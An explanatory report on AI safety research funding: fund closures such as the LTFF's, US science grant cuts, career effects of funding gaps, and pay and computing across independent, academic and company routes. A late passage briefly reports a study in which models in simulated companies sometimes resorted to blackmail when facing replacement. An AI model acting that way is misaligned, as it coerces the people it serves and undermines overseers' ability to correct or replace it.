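The LTFF gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants, according to Manifund. In 2025 the fund gave $1.2 million in 20 grants. The number of grants had therefore fallen by at least 80% before the fund announced its closure in August 2026. Researchers could have seen this coming only by watching a public database, to which EA Funds sometimes adds grants months late.

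EA Funds explains the closure but doesn't say why giving fell so far in 2025. The managers decided to step back partly because they had other work that seemed more valuable, such as Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had just started. They also thought newer funders had made the fund less necessary, and the manager who wrote the announcement was tired of the legal difficulties around unusual grants. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main reason, since about $3.7 million was left.

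EA Funds chose not to give the LTFF's name to new staff because it thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. That is fair to donors, but a researcher whose last three grants came from managers who knew their work and trusted them may have to build that trust again with someone new. The former head of the LTFF is advising the new Transformative AI Fund, which should help a little.

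The LTFF set aside about $2.8 million for people who had already applied and for other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and gave the remaining $0.9 million or so to the new fund. But someone halfway through a six-month grant, with no application pending, had to find a new funder.

As of 1 November, the public database listed no grants from the Transformative AI Fund, but it didn't yet cover the quarter in which the first ones would appear. EA Funds recognises that when decisions are slow, applicants who need an income may choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

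Closures can also hold up donations. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks that relied on two other funds, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, to choose its grants. Both of those funds are closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only one, which works on nuclear weapons policy, was ready for evaluation. If that fund passes, it will probably get a share of the donations that arrive from October 2026. Giving What We Can will hold the rest, or all of them if the fund fails, until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027. Waiting is sensible from a donor's point of view, but it delays money for salaries by several months.

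### Other programmes that ended or paused

The second Alignment Project round that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised for summer 2026 now looks doubtful. AISI's programme website, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely and points applicants to AISI's other academic grants. This statement probably came after the promise, since the website mentions that the first round is complete. AISI gives no reason. Researchers who had turned down other work to prepare for the summer round would have lost that time, and people on the shortest first-round grants might have been hoping to renew their funding through it.

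The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with over $10 million and had given out most of it by the end of 2025. It has announced no grantees in 2026. Manifund reports that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks", which suggests that the fund is running out and its backers haven't refilled it. The Meridian Institute, which originally ran the fund for the Forum, announced its closure in June 2025, so grantees had already been through one change of administrator.

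The Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowship while it reassesses the programme, and isn't taking applications in autumn 2026. The fellowship offered new doctoral students five years of support, longer than almost any other AI safety award to an individual. The pause may be temporary, but students who need to choose a university this winter will have to do so before they know whether the fellowship will resume.

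Other funders have expanded over the same period, and total funding is far higher than in 2022, so a researcher whose funder closed in 2026 probably had better alternatives than one who lost an FTX grant. But the new funds have different staff, application forms and preferences, and individual researchers can still go months without pay even if total funding grows every year.

### American public science in 2025 and 2026

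Public funding in the United States used to be stable, but it has become much less reliable. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, describes slower awards and mass cancellations of existing grants since President Trump returned to office. Griffin (2026), writing on a grant-software company's blog, counts 1,752 terminated grants at the NSF alone. Courts have ordered agencies to restore some cancelled grants, but a laboratory may already have let its staff go by the time a judge rules.

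The NSF has also been making far fewer new awards.

| Fiscal year | NSF awards | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,937 | |
| 2025 | 8,647 | −21% |
| 2026 | 6,218 | −28% |

These figures come from *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), an American Institute of Physics newsletter that uses data from Grant Witness, a nonprofit that tracks federal research grants. The 2025 count is slightly higher than the NSF's 8,377, probably because the two sources define an award differently.

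Congress didn't order this drop. It cut the NSF's budget by only 3% in 2026, but the agency ended the year with more than $1 billion unspent. An NSF spokesperson said it had carried money over for "agency priorities that are aligned with broader administration initiatives". AIP cites an earlier report in *Nature* that the agency was holding back about $1 billion for the White House's Grand Research Challenges programme. The NSF also told Physics Today that a lapse in federal funding in autumn 2025 had affected its timing, and that it was concentrating on longer and larger awards (*The shrinking NSF support for the physical sciences*, 2026).

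Delay was the bigger problem at the NIH in 2026. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, counts roughly 64,000 grants in 2024, just under 58,500 in 2025 and about 56,600 in 2026. Because of the government shutdown in October and November 2025, the agency had committed only about 5% as much grant money by the end of November as it had by the same point in earlier years. It then caught up, spending $6.6 billion in August alone, and used its whole grant budget. The number of new and competitively renewed grants fell 19% in 2025 but ended 2026 only 2% below its 2024 level.

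A year's total funding can look almost normal even if nobody knew when the money would come. A laboratory that expects a grant in December and gets it in August has to pay its staff from other funds for eight months.

*NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, 2026) collects accounts from members of the Association of American Universities. One university reported that its successful NSF proposals now wait an average of 395 days. At another, the NSF told a researcher that it would fund two proposals in spring 2025, but the grants never came, and the researcher had to let go a senior postdoc and a full-time staff member. The association lobbies for research funding and presumably chose striking cases. A survey by the American Institute of Physics gives a better idea of how common such losses are. About a fifth of the more than 2,000 physical scientists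 who responded said they had lost funding because of changes in federal policy.

In both public science and AI safety philanthropy, a few people can now change funding plans for everyone, sometimes after a researcher has received encouraging news about a grant. But the NSF still made 6,218 awards in its worst year in decades, and most of the professors who didn't get one kept their jobs.

### What funding gaps do to careers

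The most direct evidence comes from *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), in which Tham, Staudt, Perlman and Cheng linked university payroll records to tax and census data. Among laboratories that depended on a single standard NIH grant, they compared staff whose laboratory's funding lapsed for more than 30 days with staff whose funding continued. An interruption raised the chance of not working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of those pushed out of American jobs appeared to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Staff who kept working in the United States after an interruption earned 20% less than those whose funding continued.

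The effects were largest for trainees, such as PhD students and postdocs. This makes sense because a professor with a funding gap still has a post, whereas a postdoc whose salary comes from the grant may need another job within weeks. An independent researcher with one grant is more like the postdoc. An earlier paper by Tham, *Science, interrupted* (2023), found that funding delays reduced research activity but that having other grants helped, which gives some support to the advice to use several funders.

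For established scientists, losing a grant can have little effect on how much they publish. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared NIH applicants on either side of the funding line. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that applicants who missed out found money elsewhere. They could also keep working in the meantime, because a university was usually paying at least some of their salary. The finding therefore doesn't show that grants matter little to researchers without that support.

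*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), by Wang, Jones and Wang, is more relevant to early-career researchers. It compared junior scientists who had narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who had narrowly won one. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH's records by more than 10%, though that doesn't always mean leaving science. Those who stayed went on to write more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. The loss of weaker scientists didn't fully explain this, so some people may respond to failure by doing better work. But they still needed an income while they improved.

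Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI safety. The LTFF could provide the data for one, because its managers scored applications and approved those above a threshold. If EA Funds shared the scores with a researcher under suitable privacy rules, the researcher could compare people who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed. The sample would be small, but it could show whether being refused leads people to leave the field or mostly to take jobs at organisations. The managers wanted many grantees to take such jobs, so not everyone who stopped working independently should be counted as a loss.

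### Who has a cushion

Universities often keep bridge funds, small reserves for paying staff between grants. A department might cover a technician for six months while a professor resubmits a proposal. These funds work well only when few laboratories have gaps at the same time. Agarwal reports that many universities' bridge funds are running out. Joshua Rosenbloom, an economist quoted in Zhang's *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (2026), says people are less willing to spend their reserves when they can't tell whether a cut is temporary. A university that expects grants to return next year has good reason to keep a team together, but if the cut may be permanent, the money might only postpone layoffs.

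Hard money, the part of a salary that the institution itself pays, protects researchers better because it doesn't run out after a few months, but the share it covers varies a lot. It usually covers all of a mathematician's nine-month salary. A professor at the school of public health who earned $100,000, with 20% from the school, would get $5,000 over a three-month gap in grant funding instead of the usual $25,000, unless the school paid more.

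Jobs at AI companies have no renewal date, but employees can lose them at short notice. Employees who are laid off often get severance pay, and American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. They can usually claim unemployment benefits as well, while self-employed people in the United States generally can't. An independent researcher whose grant ends normally gets none of these. The grant agreement set the end date, so the funder has no reason to treat it as a dismissal.

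The remaining way to cover a gap between grants is savings. For a researcher paid $80,000 a year, a three-month gap costs $20,000. Saving that much by putting aside a tenth of every six-month grant would take five grants, or two and a half years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the chance of a gap before then is about 59%. People who have savings from a well-paid job, or a partner with a salary, can take this risk more easily. Short grants therefore select partly for wealth, which is a poor predictor of who will do good research.

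Some researchers get a few of an employee's protections through virtual research institutes, which administer grants for scattered members and have little or no campus. In the LTFF's 2020 discussion, a board member of one such institute, IGDORE, said that these institutes could apply for academic funding and act as formal employers, which may bring healthcare or welfare benefits. Another participant calculated that self-employment left them better off for their own project in the United States. Employment through an institute would also normally end with the grant, so it would not prevent a gap in funding, although it may make one easier to get through.

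Funders could provide a cushion by promising a final payment to anyone whose grant they don't renew. If 20% of people with six-month grants of $40,000 weren't renewed, and each received another three months of support, worth $20,000, the average cost would be $4,000 per grant, or 10%. Those people would have three months to find a job or another funder, and all grantees could spend the last weeks of their grants finishing their research instead of writing applications. The promise would not have helped FTX grantees, because it depends on the funder still having money, but the LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it decided to close.

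## Pay, posts and computing compared with universities and companies

A researcher living on an $80,000 grant in California can have less to spend than a postdoc there on a $70,000 salary. Safety researchers at AI companies earn several times as much as either. Companies can also run some experiments that nobody outside them can.

### What each route pays

Personal grants don't follow a pay scale. BlueDot's career transition grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organisations in AI safety and related fields, offers up to $500,000 for a career transition, according to Manifund. These are totals for periods of different lengths, so they can't be compared directly with salaries.

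In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published hypothetical grants based on real applications. These examples are more useful because most specify a duration. A theoretical computer scientist with a PhD, living somewhere cheap, would get $55,000 for a year, and a researcher with a machine learning PhD would get $120,000. A physics PhD student moving into AI safety would get $7,500 for four months, equivalent to $22,500 a year. The fund's real grants averaged $34,600 in the year to March 2023, but many covered only a few months.

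The borderline applications that the Long-Term Future Fund later published fall in the same range. Three people who wanted to spend three months each on a benchmark asked for $65,000, which is about $87,000 a year per person. Another applicant asked for $60,000 for six months of work on deception, or $120,000 a year. Job advertisements often state the pay, but one reader of the 2023 examples wanted to know whether people who live on grants ask for enough, and how much it hurts an application to ask for too much.

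Fellowships pay a set rate and usually come with more support. MATS will pay a stipend of $19,200 for its 12-week programme in summer 2027, up from $15,000 in summer 2026, and will double its computing budget from $12,000 to $24,000. It will also provide free housing, food and travel. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month on its Astra Fellowship. Anthropic offered the fellows in its May and July 2026 groups $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000, with a shared workspace and some benefits. Anthropic's fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, whereas MATS will cover an American exchange visa.

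Universities pay junior researchers less than Anthropic pays its fellows. The NSF's graduate fellowship pays PhD students $37,000 a year, and UKRI set a minimum stipend of £20,780, tax-free, for 2025–26. The NIH's minimum for a new postdoc on its training awards was $62,232 in 2025. British postdocs typically earn around £37,000 to £47,000 a year, while an Anthropic fellow in London, on £2,310 a week, would earn about £40,000 in four months.

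Pay at government institutes and nonprofits falls between university and company pay. AISI has advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, plus a generous civil service pension. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has offered more than $250,000 for technical posts, but many smaller groups pay far less. Funders can also pay their own staff well. Manifund lists software engineering jobs at Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's grant process, with salaries of $250,000 to $350,000. These engineers could earn more than three times what many of the individuals SFF funds live on.

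AI companies pay the most. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises $350,000 to $500,000 a year in San Francisco, and OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* advertises $380,000 to $500,000. Both jobs also include shares. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025) offered $310,000 to $460,000, plus bonuses and family health insurance. In Britain, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) offered £250,000 to £270,000, so the bottom of its range was about 70% above the top of AISI's.

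| Route | Country | Pay at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student, UKRI minimum | UK | £20,780 |
| PhD student, NSF fellowship | US | $37,000 |
| Postdoc | UK | about £37,000–£47,000 |
| New postdoc, NIH minimum | US | $62,232 |
| LTFF examples, researchers with PhDs | mostly unstated | $55,000–$120,000 |
| MATS, 2027 | US or UK | $76,800, plus housing and food |
| Astra Fellowship | US | $100,800 |
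| AISI research post | UK | about £65,000–£145,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | US | $200,200 |
| Anthropic alignment job | UK | £250,000–£270,000 |
| Anthropic alignment job | US | $350,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI agent safety job | US | $380,000–$500,000 |

The fellowships' annual rates are only for comparison, since no fellow receives a four-month stipend for a full year. MATS fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent groups. MATS has paid $7,680 a month for living costs and housing during the extension. A fellow who gets the full extension has about 15 months of support, longer than most personal grants.

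### One person's annual budget

Suppose the same person could spend 2026 in the San Francisco Bay Area as an independent researcher, a postdoc or an employee of an AI company. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- The independent has an $80,000 grant that covers all 12 months and counts as self-employment income.
- The postdoc earns $70,000, since universities in expensive cities often pay more than the NIH minimum. The company employee earns $350,000, the bottom of Anthropic's range.
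- A desk costs $400 a month and light use of computing costs $500 a month.
- Health insurance costs the independent $600 a month without a subsidy and costs the postdoc $50 a month. The company pays for its employee's.
- Everyone puts $4,000 into a pension. The company pays this for its employee, but the university doesn't.
- The person is single. The table leaves out income tax, state payroll charges and company shares.

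| | Independent | Postdoc | Company employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $80,000 | $70,000 | $350,000 |
| Desk | −$4,800 | $0 | $0 |
| Computing | −$6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Federal payroll tax | −$9,800 | −$5,400 | −$17,900 |
| Health insurance | −$7,200 | −$600 | $0 |
| Pension | −$4,000 | −$4,000 | $0 |
| **Left before income tax** | **$48,200** | **$60,000** | **$332,100** |

The independent researcher starts with $10,000 more than the postdoc but ends up with $11,800 less. This is partly because self-employed people in the US pay both halves of payroll tax, whereas employers pay half of it for their staff. The independent researcher would need a grant of about $94,000 to match the postdoc.

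A grant's tax status matters almost as much as its size. If the money counted as a fellowship rather than payment for services, the independent researcher would usually owe no payroll tax and would keep $58,000, nearly as much as the postdoc. But they would earn no credit towards a state pension for that year, and might not be able to deduct the cost of the desk and computing from their taxable income.

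At the LTFF's higher rate of $120,000 a year, the independent researcher would keep about $82,600, far more than the postdoc, so independent research does not always pay less than academic research.

The independent researcher can also move somewhere cheaper, whereas the jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic require some time in the office and a postdoc generally has to live near the university. Rent that was $1,000 a month lower would save $12,000 a year, enough to make up the whole difference from the postdoc's pay. Moving is harder for someone whose work depends on meeting other researchers in Berkeley or London.

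Moving would do little to close the gap with the company. Its employee keeps almost seven times as much as the independent researcher, and most of that gap would remain after income tax. An employee who saved $80,000 a year after tax could pay for a year of independent work with each year's savings, without applying for funding. For people who can get such a job and would still want to leave it after a few years, working at a company first may be the most reliable way to fund independent research.

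### Places and selectivity

No route publishes complete figures for how many people it takes, so most of these estimates are rough.

| Route | Estimated places a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All technical fellowships | 2,000–2,500 | *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*'s estimate for 2026 |
| MATS | 240 | Two programmes of about 120 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 120 | More than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
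| BlueDot career transition grants | About 100 | 95 by 1 November 2026, including biosecurity |
| LTFF | 20 | Grants in 2025, not all to individuals |
| Anthropic jobs taken by former fellows | 40 | Over 35% of its fellows |
| AISI research posts | 25 | A guess that it fills a quarter of about 100 technical posts each year |

There are far more places on training programmes than there are personal grants. MATS alone takes more people in a year than BlueDot funds for a sustained period, though MATS places are shorter.

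For summer 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers, a success rate of 5.4%. Three programmes earlier, there were 878 applications. The success rate is similar to those of the open grant calls, but applying to MATS takes longer than filling in a BlueDot form. The first stage takes a few hours, including a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants who advance to the coding test for experimental work need another three to five hours, and individual mentors may add interviews and tasks. The deadline for the programme that starts in January 2027 was in early September, with final offers due in November.

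Anthropic doesn't publish how many people apply for its fellowship or jobs. It says it cares more about fellows' ability to do research than about their credentials, and that they don't need a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers. Its permanent alignment jobs ask for at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. OpenAI's agent safety job doesn't require earlier safety work, so a strong machine learning engineer could take it without first having a grant or fellowship.

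University posts are the hardest to count. The Alignment Project's 60 projects would create 60 posts if each hired one postdoc, but some will hire none and others may pay people who already have jobs. Schmidt Sciences is offering a few unusually well-paid places. Manifund reports that Schmidt's AI institute will take up to three fellows in residence for 2027, at $160,000 each, with alignment and interpretability among the preferred subjects.

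The shortage of senior researchers affects all the routes, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that recent progress in AI has shifted demand further towards experienced staff. The review describes the ability to manage people as particularly hard to find. Six months of working alone can show an employer some self-direction, but it is less useful for learning to manage people.

### Computing and access to models

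Fellowships give their researchers far more computing than most personal grants could buy. MATS allows up to $16,000 a month for computing on its technical tracks in winter 2027 and up to $8,000 on the others. Astra and the Anthropic fellowship both provide about $15,000 a month. Over four months, an Anthropic fellow gets about $60,000 for computing alone, while BlueDot's average career transition grant is $59,000 and has to cover the recipient's living costs.

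If renting a high-end AI chip costs $2.50 an hour, $15,000 pays for 6,000 hours, enough to run eight chips continuously for a month. The $500 a month in the budget example pays for 200 hours, or one chip for about eight days. That is enough to study a small model or lightly retrain a medium-sized one, but one failed experiment can use up the month's budget.

Independents can save money by using free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both run programmes that give outside researchers access to their models up to a limit, often around $1,000. This might cover thousands of short test conversations, but long tasks in which a model acts as an agent use it up much faster. Independents can also ask for computing money in a grant application, and BlueDot's rapid grants are well suited to that.

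University researchers can often use a shared cluster for little or nothing, though they may have to queue. American academics can apply for computing through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a government pilot programme, and British ones can apply to use Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips. Nvidia's promised $250 million of computing for British research should add to the supply. Independent researchers will generally find such resources easier to get with a university partner, so not having a host institution can limit their access to computing as well as money.

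Company researchers have some access that outside researchers cannot buy. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes a team that studies how and when unsafe behaviours and goals emerge during a model's training, and tries changes to that training. Outsiders can study only OpenAI's finished models. Some research groups have released copies of smaller models saved at many points during training, which allow similar studies, but the results may not hold for the largest models.

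Companies also have records of how people use their products. OpenAI's agent safety researchers collect incidents in which deployed agents did something harmful, turn them into training data and check whether the next model does better. Outsiders cannot repeat this because they have neither the incidents nor the ability to retrain the model. Anthropic's alignment staff assess new models before release. Government institutes also get some early access, but independent researchers normally have to wait for the release.

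Still, a lot of influential work needs no inside access. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and the same paid services as everyone else. One group put 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. The models sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Another group had a model with a preference for owls generate lists of numbers, and found that a second model trained on those numbers can develop the same preference if both started from the same base model.

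A skilled independent could have run versions of both experiments, but the fellows had a larger budget and their mentors at Anthropic proposed the initial ideas. Good ideas from people who know a company's unpublished results may be as valuable as the computing, and are much harder for a grant to provide. Independents are at the smallest disadvantage in theoretical work, which needs little computing.

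### Moving between the routes

Nobody appears to track independent researchers as a group, so the best evidence on where they go comes from fellowships. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment and 29%, the second-largest group, were doing alignment research independently at the time.

MATS now reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, but doesn't say how many of them are independent. In *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, Constellation puts the figure at over 80% for the first group of Astra fellows, counting only full-time roles. An earlier Anthropic posting reported that over 40% of its fellows had received a full-time offer from the company, and the latest announcement says that over 35% joined. The second figure is naturally lower, because some people turn offers down.

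These success rates can't apply to every fellowship. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing technical fellowships in 2026 found work in AI safety, the field would need about 1,800 new places in one year. That is more than one commenter's guess of 1,400 people working in the whole field, and would still be a large increase if the field were twice that size. Some people are counted more than once, since about one in nine alumni of the more advanced fellowships goes on to another. MATS, Astra and Anthropic choose from many strong applicants who might have found jobs anyway, and graduates of less well-known programmes probably do worse.

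Living on grants after the MATS programme may have become less common, according to a 2025 survey of its alumni. In MATS's table of 106 respondents, about 77% of those in earlier groups had received funding since finishing, compared with about 25% in later groups. People in the later groups may have gone straight into jobs or had less time to win a grant. The evidence is weak because alumni chose whether to respond, the analysis treated blank answers as "no", and the written summary doesn't fully match the tables.

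Some people leave the field because they can find neither a grant nor a job. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a researcher who had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then turned him down, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely. He had settled on $5,000 a month, out of which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without work. Someone in his position today could apply to far more funders, but a remote researcher with family ties outside Berkeley or London could still struggle to find a post.

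Most people probably do independent research for a few months to a couple of years before taking a job, starting a PhD or changing careers. Fellowships are designed to lead to other positions, the LTFF expected not to renew most of its grants, and employers pay much more. A few people do stay independent for years, especially in theoretical work, where a company's computers are less useful. The alumni figures can't show how many others would have stayed independent if offered a three-year grant.

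### Whether short grants are a good test

The case for short grants rests partly on cost. A six-month grant of $40,000 equals about six weeks' pay at the lowest salary in Anthropic's range. Many applicants are also hard to judge on paper, and a few months of work would reveal more about them than another interview. In its 2023 examples, the LTFF described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university, with some interest in the field and above-average but not exceptional ability. Their mentor might be excited about a project that the fund's managers found unconvincing.

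A short test also benefits the applicant. Someone who discovers that they dislike working alone can take a job without having spent five years on a PhD. Even a grant that doesn't lead to good research is useful if an able person learns from it that they would do better somewhere else.

The opposing view is that repeated short tests favour work that produces results quickly. A researcher who needs a new grant every six months will be tempted to build a benchmark, which can be ready in three months, rather than start on a theory that may take three years. A failed first attempt can also make the next grant harder to get. One of the LTFF's invented applicants was a computer scientist whom the fund had previously paid to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results. The applicant wanted $85,000 for a year to move into agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed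 systems reason. The fund thought it would support this person only if it had much more money than it was aiming to raise.

Fellowships have a similar bias. MATS applicants apply to work with particular mentors, and Anthropic's mentors propose projects for their fellows to choose from and shape. This helps newcomers avoid bad ideas, but a person whose idea interests none of the mentors has to drop it or look for a personal grant. Those grants compete with company jobs that pay several times as much. An interpretability researcher whose grant is running out can apply for such a job, whereas a researcher in an unfashionable area may have to change subjects to get one.

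Short grants don't always disadvantage theoretical research, however. The LTFF included a year of independent research by a theoretical computer scientist among the few projects it would fund even if it had only $100,000 to spend. The applicant was highly recommended and lived somewhere cheap, which made the grant worth funding at $55,000. Short grants are a greater problem for researchers without such a reputation, because they have to earn one before the money runs out.

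Funders could use short grants to choose people and then give the best of them longer grants. The longer grants need not cost much more per year. The LTFF's borderline cases included a PhD student who wanted $175,000 for three years, or about $58,000 a year, which is less than half the annual rate of the independent researcher who wanted $60,000 for six months. The university would also give the student a supervisor, a desk and probably access to a computing cluster. An independent researcher might need $94,000 a year to match the living standard of a postdoc in California, so a three-year grant would cost about $280,000. That is more than BlueDot offers in a career transition grant, but less than the lowest annual salary Anthropic advertises for an alignment researcher in San Francisco.
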